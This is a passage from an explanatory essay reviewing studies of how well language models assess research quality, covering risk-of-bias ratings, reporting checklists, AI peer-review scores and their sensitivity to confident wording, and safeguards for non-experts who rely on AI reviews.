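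The rules add little for the strongest model, which still differs from the experts in 29% of cases. Those disagreements must come from the model's answers to the questions or from the experts' ratings. With the rules applied, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts on 84% of ratings for measurement but only 63% for missing data, its lowest score.

Huang and colleagues emphasise a less favourable result, that Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rules at every step, from questions to overall verdict, in only 45.1% of assessments. But this figure measures consistency with the algorithm, which human assessors may override. In Gandhi's data, for example, one published review rated a trial low risk overall despite rating it high risk in one domain.

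A model can find the right passage and still judge it differently from human assessors. In a second test by Huang and colleagues, which used the older tool, models reached a different verdict in 19% to 40% of the cases where they had quoted nearly the same text as the assessors.

Training on past judgements helps somewhat. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 4,321 ratings made with the older tool. The trained model was right on about 74% of 161 new ratings, compared with 52–60% for the untrained model. The correct rating was "low risk" in 68% of cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have been nearly as accurate. Two clinicians who checked the model's ratings raised its accuracy to 82% and 85%, but each left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Li, Chen and colleagues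 left judgements of selective reporting to people.

### Checklists for reporting, and studies without randomisation

Reporting checklists should suit models better, because they cover only what a paper says. CONSORT, for example, lists what the report of a randomised trial should include. EMJ's *LLMs Improve Evaluation of AI Trial Reporting* describes a study that tested models on a version of CONSORT for trials of AI tools, and variants of GPT-4 did best. But a paper can meet every reporting requirement while describing a bad method.

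Even reporting items leave room for interpretation. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5-mini, apply a 21-item checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder. The checklist is for studies that sort people into groups by how they change over time. On one yes-or-no item, the models agreed with the human experts only about 10% of the time. Guessing would usually do better, so the models had probably understood the question differently from the experts.

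Van der Kuil and colleagues then rewrote the troublesome items. They split double questions, removed "if so" follow-ups and replaced vague terms with things a reader could observe in the text, and agreement rose. The rewriting also changed who makes the judgement. An assessor has to know the condition to decide whether follow-up was "adequate", but not to check whether it lasted at least a year. In the second case a specialist has already set the threshold for every study, which works only when the same threshold suits them all.

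Field knowledge is harder to replace with a checklist when a study isn't randomised. Researchers often assess these studies with ROBINS-I, which requires assessors to list the important confounders before they judge a study. To assess a comparison of people who did and didn't receive a blood thinner, they need to know that doctors may avoid prescribing it to patients who fall often. They can't rely on the paper for this list, since it may omit the same factor.

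Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026) tested versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT with ROBINS-I on 171 such studies. They kept only ratings on which two human teams had agreed, which should have made the models' task easier. Gemini still matched the overall human rating for only 40.0% of studies, and GPT for 23.0%. Claude usually gave the same answer twice but often disagreed with the human ratings, so its consistency didn't show that it was accurate. Confounders can't be the only difficulty, because GPT also matched only 14.3% of the ratings on how researchers had selected participants.

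### Sorting the questions by who can answer them

These studies suggest that a checklist can give a model a list of things to look for and rules for combining the answers, though software should apply those rules. A checklist can't explain why patients with a particular illness leave a trial, which confounders matter for a particular drug, or when to overrule the judgment the rules produce. A model may have learned these things in training, but overall agreement scores can't show whether it has.

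A better study would compare answers to individual questions. *ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides answers to 8,954 signalling questions about 521 trials in children, which could supply the material. Specialists would first label each question by whether its answer comes from the paper, the trial's registered plan or clinical knowledge. Current models, trained assessors from outside the specialty and a different group of specialists would then answer every question, and software would calculate the ratings. Each model and outside assessor would do half the trials with a page of clinical facts from a specialist and half without. For non-randomised studies, the page would list the confounders.

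The set should include trials whose researchers later traced the missing patients, so that the answers could be checked against what happened to those patients as well as against other people's opinions. If neither the models nor the outsiders could match the specialists on the clinical questions without the page, the checklist would not have replaced field knowledge. If only the outsiders needed the page, the models already had the knowledge, and the checklist had indicated when to use it.

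## Can a reader without expertise rely on the review?

A grant officer who isn't a radiologist receives an AI review of the invented X-ray study. One of its five criticisms concerns the chest tubes. Another is that the team should have used X-rays taken while patients were breathing out, when a collapsed lung is supposedly easier to see. Doctors used to take such X-rays routinely, but studies found that these images add little, so a radiologist would reject that criticism. Both criticisms are specific and plausible, and the grant officer can't tell from the wording which to believe.

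A reader without expertise might believe a bad criticism, or trust a review that leaves out the paper's most important flaw. The evidence allows a rough estimate of the first risk.

### The odds in a five-item review

In the study of *Nature*-family papers by Kim and colleagues, specialists rated 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92.3% for the best-rated human reviewer. If errors are independent, the chance that five criticisms include at least one bad one is

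GPT-5.2: 1 − 0.862⁵ = 52%

Best-rated human: 1 − 0.923⁵ = 33%

So a gap of six percentage points per criticism becomes a gap of 19 points per review. But human referees in that study typically made about twice as many criticisms as a model. If a human report makes ten criticisms, each with a 92.3% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is mistaken rises to 55%. A full human report is therefore about as likely as a model's review to contain a mistake, but it normally goes to an editor and authors who can spot it.

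Errors in a review are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a paper may base several criticisms on the same misreading. In that case, fewer than 52% of reviews would contain a bad criticism, but some reviews would be mostly wrong.

The share of invalid criticisms also depends on the system. Phan and colleagues found that about 3.6% of the flaws alleged by Reviewer2 were invalid, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer. At those rates, a review with five criticisms has a 17% chance of including at least one invalid criticism if it comes from Reviewer2, and a 59% chance if it comes from CycleReviewer. These figures are lower bounds, because the model that checked the flaws seldom rejected vague ones.

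The second risk, that the review misses a flaw, is harder to estimate, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 30 of 100 studies have a decisive flaw, and a model finds 60% of those flaws but wrongly reports one in 10% of the sound studies. It would pass 63 sound studies and 12 flawed ones. A clean review would then lower the chance of a decisive flaw from 30% to 16%, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

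### More runs, longer lists

Running the model again can catch flaws it missed, but it also adds more bad criticisms. In the example from Jayaram and colleagues, ten runs leave about 100 issues to sift for one critical error. At that rate, a person would need 29 runs, and would have to sift about 290 issues, for a 95% chance of finding the error.

A specialist who spent three minutes on each of the 100 issues would finish in five hours. A non-expert can't sift the issues this way. Trusting the ones that come up most often would mislead them in this example, because the critical error comes up in about one run in ten, while a misreading that the model makes easily could come up in most runs.

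Google's PAT uses web search to remove some of the bad criticisms. A search can show that a theorem doesn't exist, but it is less likely to show whether the authors misapplied a real one.

### Is the overall score a safer guide?

A reader who can't judge the criticisms may look at the score instead, but some models' scores would be useless for this. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

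Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, most of which contradicted something elsewhere in the paper. For example, one abstract gives a 2.5× speed-up where the results give 2.25×. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check numbers and figures. Adding the figures to the input raised the scores but lowered the detection rate. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they hadn't been given, so a detailed comment doesn't prove that the model had access to the material it describes.

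Newer models catch far more planted errors, and their scores are more informative. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, matched by topic. The table shows median scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is just above the acceptance threshold.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Accepted as poster | Accepted as talk |
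|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but unlike the human reviewers, none distinguished talks from posters. To use the scores, a reader would also have to know how each model usually scores papers, since a 6 from Gemini was typical of a rejected paper. The models' reviews criticized missing comparisons with rival methods more often than the human reviews did, and computing requirements less often.

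*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among 12 models on 898 papers. GPT-5.4 scored ICLR 2025 papers 0.54 points below the human average, and Llama-3.3-70B scored them 1.81 points above it. Nearly all the models, including some that gave low scores, reported more confidence in their reviews than the human reviewers did, so a model's stated confidence isn't much help either.

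But a conference may reject a sound paper for lack of novelty, so matching its decisions isn't the same as judging soundness. A more direct test is to damage a paper and see whether its score falls. Nguyen and Bagci (2026) did this in *PaperAnchor* with 60 recent papers and three current Anthropic models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They changed five numbers in each paper's text to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When Haiku or Sonnet reviewed the same undamaged paper twice, the two scores differed by more than that.

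The small drop may be reasonable, because an editor could treat a wrong number as something to correct before publication. A model may also quote a wrong value in its summary without noticing that it is wrong. The results are harder to excuse in a harsher test, where Nguyen and Bagci removed the whole experiments section and every table. Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5 and Haiku not at all. Unless the models assumed that the file was incomplete, their scores had little to do with whether the evidence supported the claims.

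A reader can therefore learn more from the written criticisms than from the score. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* describes the same mismatch between criticisms and score in an older model, ChatGPT-4o, which pointed out limitations in a study's methods but did so in a positive tone and didn't give the study a low score.

### Confident writing

A paper's wording can also change its score. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write two versions of each of 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of which had been accepted. One version used confident language, and the other was full of hedges such as "appears" and "tends to". The claims and evidence were supposed to stay the same. Six models then reviewed each version separately, and a score above 4.5 out of 10 counted as acceptance.

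| Model | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

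The last two models rarely changed a decision, but only because they accepted almost every paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, although its scores for the original papers did help distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. It would score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

Most of the effect seems to come from a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The hedged versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals, and they did worst on an automatic check of whether the content had stayed the same. Some models may therefore have interpreted the claims as weaker. But a weaker claim needs less evidence, so hedging shouldn't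 make a paper less sound.

Rewriting papers to sound more or less like the work of native English speakers had little effect. But there is some evidence that models favour papers written by models. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers scored model-written papers higher than matched human-written ones. In the 15 pairs where the score gap most favoured the model-written paper, human annotators preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model-written one in 33.3%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, they can't show how often model reviewers get such comparisons wrong.

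### Why a well-liked review can be wrong

Organisers often judge AI reviews by surveying people about them. The largest such survey comes from the AAAI-26 pilot. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them. Each response covered one AI or human review and rated agreement with statements about it from −2 to 2. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points nobody had considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the research design (0.49). But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (0.22).

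Those last two results are a problem for a non-expert, who can't discard trivial or mistaken points as an author can. Among the reviewers and senior researchers, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. But 46.6% also agreed that it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch.

Participation was voluntary, and the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors also preferred the AI reviews more strongly than the other groups did, so the pooled averages depend partly on who answered.

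A small pilot at the medical journal *BMJ* had similar results. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues compared 25 reviews by older models with ten human reviews of the same five submissions. One experienced editor rated each review on eight questions, using a five-point scale. The models averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human reviewers, and 4.00 for constructiveness, compared with 3.00. These figures are preliminary because they come from five papers and one editor. The researchers plan to extend the study to 200 submissions.

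An editor can tell from the text of a review whether it is thorough, constructive and clearly organised, but checking whether it is correct requires going back to the paper, and sometimes to facts outside it. The criticism about breathing out would probably score well for constructiveness, because it identifies a specific weakness and proposes a remedy. The AAAI respondents knew the subject and could have checked such points, but the survey recorded only their opinions.

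Automatic ratings of reviews have a similar weakness. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 measures of review quality that use a language model as the judge. It applied them to 674 human reviews and 4,044 rewrites that kept the same judgements and arguments in different words. Twenty-three measures gave the rewrites significantly different scores, including measures of analytical depth and technical accuracy. One set of measures tended to rate the rewrites higher and another rated them lower. The six that stayed stable mostly count specific things, such as how many insights a review contains or how much of it criticises the paper, and a count of insights includes wrong ones. A website that displayed such a quality score beside each AI review could give a non-expert false confidence.

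### What happens when non-experts check AI output

There seems to be no published experiment in which people outside a field use a model's critique to decide whether a paper's methods are sound. In the closest studies, people check simpler statements.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, recruited 162 members of the American public to check an AI system's answers to questions about three popular science articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from a second model.

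The published averages are enough to work out how often people fell for a wrong answer. If *q* is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, then

*q* = (share of all answers accepted − overall accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

| Help provided | All answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
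| Model's explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

People who read the model's explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, but they were as confident in their judgements as the other groups. Their acceptance of wrong answers is hard to see from overall accuracy, because when 70% of the answers are right, a reader who accepts nearly all of them still judges most of them correctly.

Irons and colleagues put the explanations at a disadvantage by telling the second model to justify every answer, right or wrong, while participants believed it was checking the answers. A model that actually checked them should do better. People with the full text were the most accurate on answers that combined information from several parts of the article, and most criticisms of a study's design also combine information in this way.

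Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people a harder task, checking 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the AI's search results and selected evidence raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Even the evidence alone stopped helping as people gained practice, so a safeguard that works in a one-hour trial may not keep working.

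Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running the AI 50 times and counting how often the answers agreed, which is more informative than asking a model how sure it is. A review system could do the same for each criticism and refer those with inconsistent answers to a person. The raters in that study could look facts up online, but a grant officer probably couldn't resolve a dispute about chest tubes that way, so the uncertain criticisms would have to go to a specialist.

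### Comparing the safeguards

Quoting evidence takes little effort, and it works best against misreadings. If a model claims that a team tested its classifier on 200 images and quotes the sentence, anyone can check the number. Quotations help much less when the model claims that something is missing, because the reader would have to search the whole paper. They also can't show that the quoted practice is a problem. Kim and colleagues required quotations for every criticism, but 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were still incorrect or unclear.

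Software can settle some disputes about numbers by recalculating them from the data, so the reader needs no expertise. But it has to run automatically. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six wrong numbers in each of 24 draft papers and had Sonnet 5.5 revise them. On average, 3.08 errors per draft survived without a checking tool and 2.96 when Sonnet had the option of using one. None survived when the software ran after every edit and reported the correct values. People might ignore an optional "verify" button in the same way.

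A second model can check the criticisms and remove fabricated references and claims that contradict the paper. In the AAAI system, the model criticised and revised its own review, but respondents still thought its reviews more prone to technical errors than human ones. A model from another developer would be more independent, though different models often make the same mistakes. In Tampered ML, a model's verdict could also depend on which design came first.

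If a checker removed half of the bad criticisms and a tenth of the good ones, the chance that a five-item review from GPT-5.2 contained a bad criticism would fall from 52% to 30%. But more than a third of reviews would lose at least one good criticism. If the checker removed the criticism about the tubes, the grant officer would be worse off than without the checker.

Only a specialist can supply knowledge that both models lack, but she doesn't need to review the whole paper. The grant officer could ask a radiologist whether many of the images would show a chest tube and whether a classifier could exploit that, which might take ten minutes. This is probably the best use of a specialist's time when one or two criticisms would change the decision and the user can tell which ones. The user may not be able to, because AI reviews often overemphasise minor points.

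A specialist who sees only the AI's criticisms may also let them limit her own thinking. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated one paper on the basis of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper can't show that the critique caused the agreement, but the radiologist could easily take the precaution of naming her own main worry about the study before she sees the AI review. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less excessively on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Naming her worry first would also give her a chance to raise the tubes if the AI had missed them.

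### Testing a safeguard on the people who would use it

A useful trial would recruit people who have to act on research outside their own field, such as journalists and grant officers, give them papers, and ask whether each paper's main conclusion is safe to rely on. Specialists would decide the right answers beforehand. Some participants would get only the paper, and others would also get a plain AI review. The rest would get the paper and the review with one safeguard each, such as quotations, a second model's check or a specialist's answer to one question.

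The reviews should include some that allege a serious flaw in a sound paper and some that miss the real flaw in an unsound one. If most of the reviews were right, people could score well by believing every review, as they did with the explanations in the study by Irons and colleagues. The researchers should therefore report the results for misleading reviews separately.

A safeguard works if people make more correct decisions with it than with the plain review, and if a misleading review leaves them no worse off than reading the paper alone. The trial should test participants again after they have used the safeguard for several weeks, since the benefit may fade with practice. If quotations or a second model passed this test, non-experts could use AI reviews without an expert's help for the kinds of paper in the trial. If only the specialist's answer passed, they would still need to consult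 someone in the field, but perhaps for ten minutes instead of a full review.
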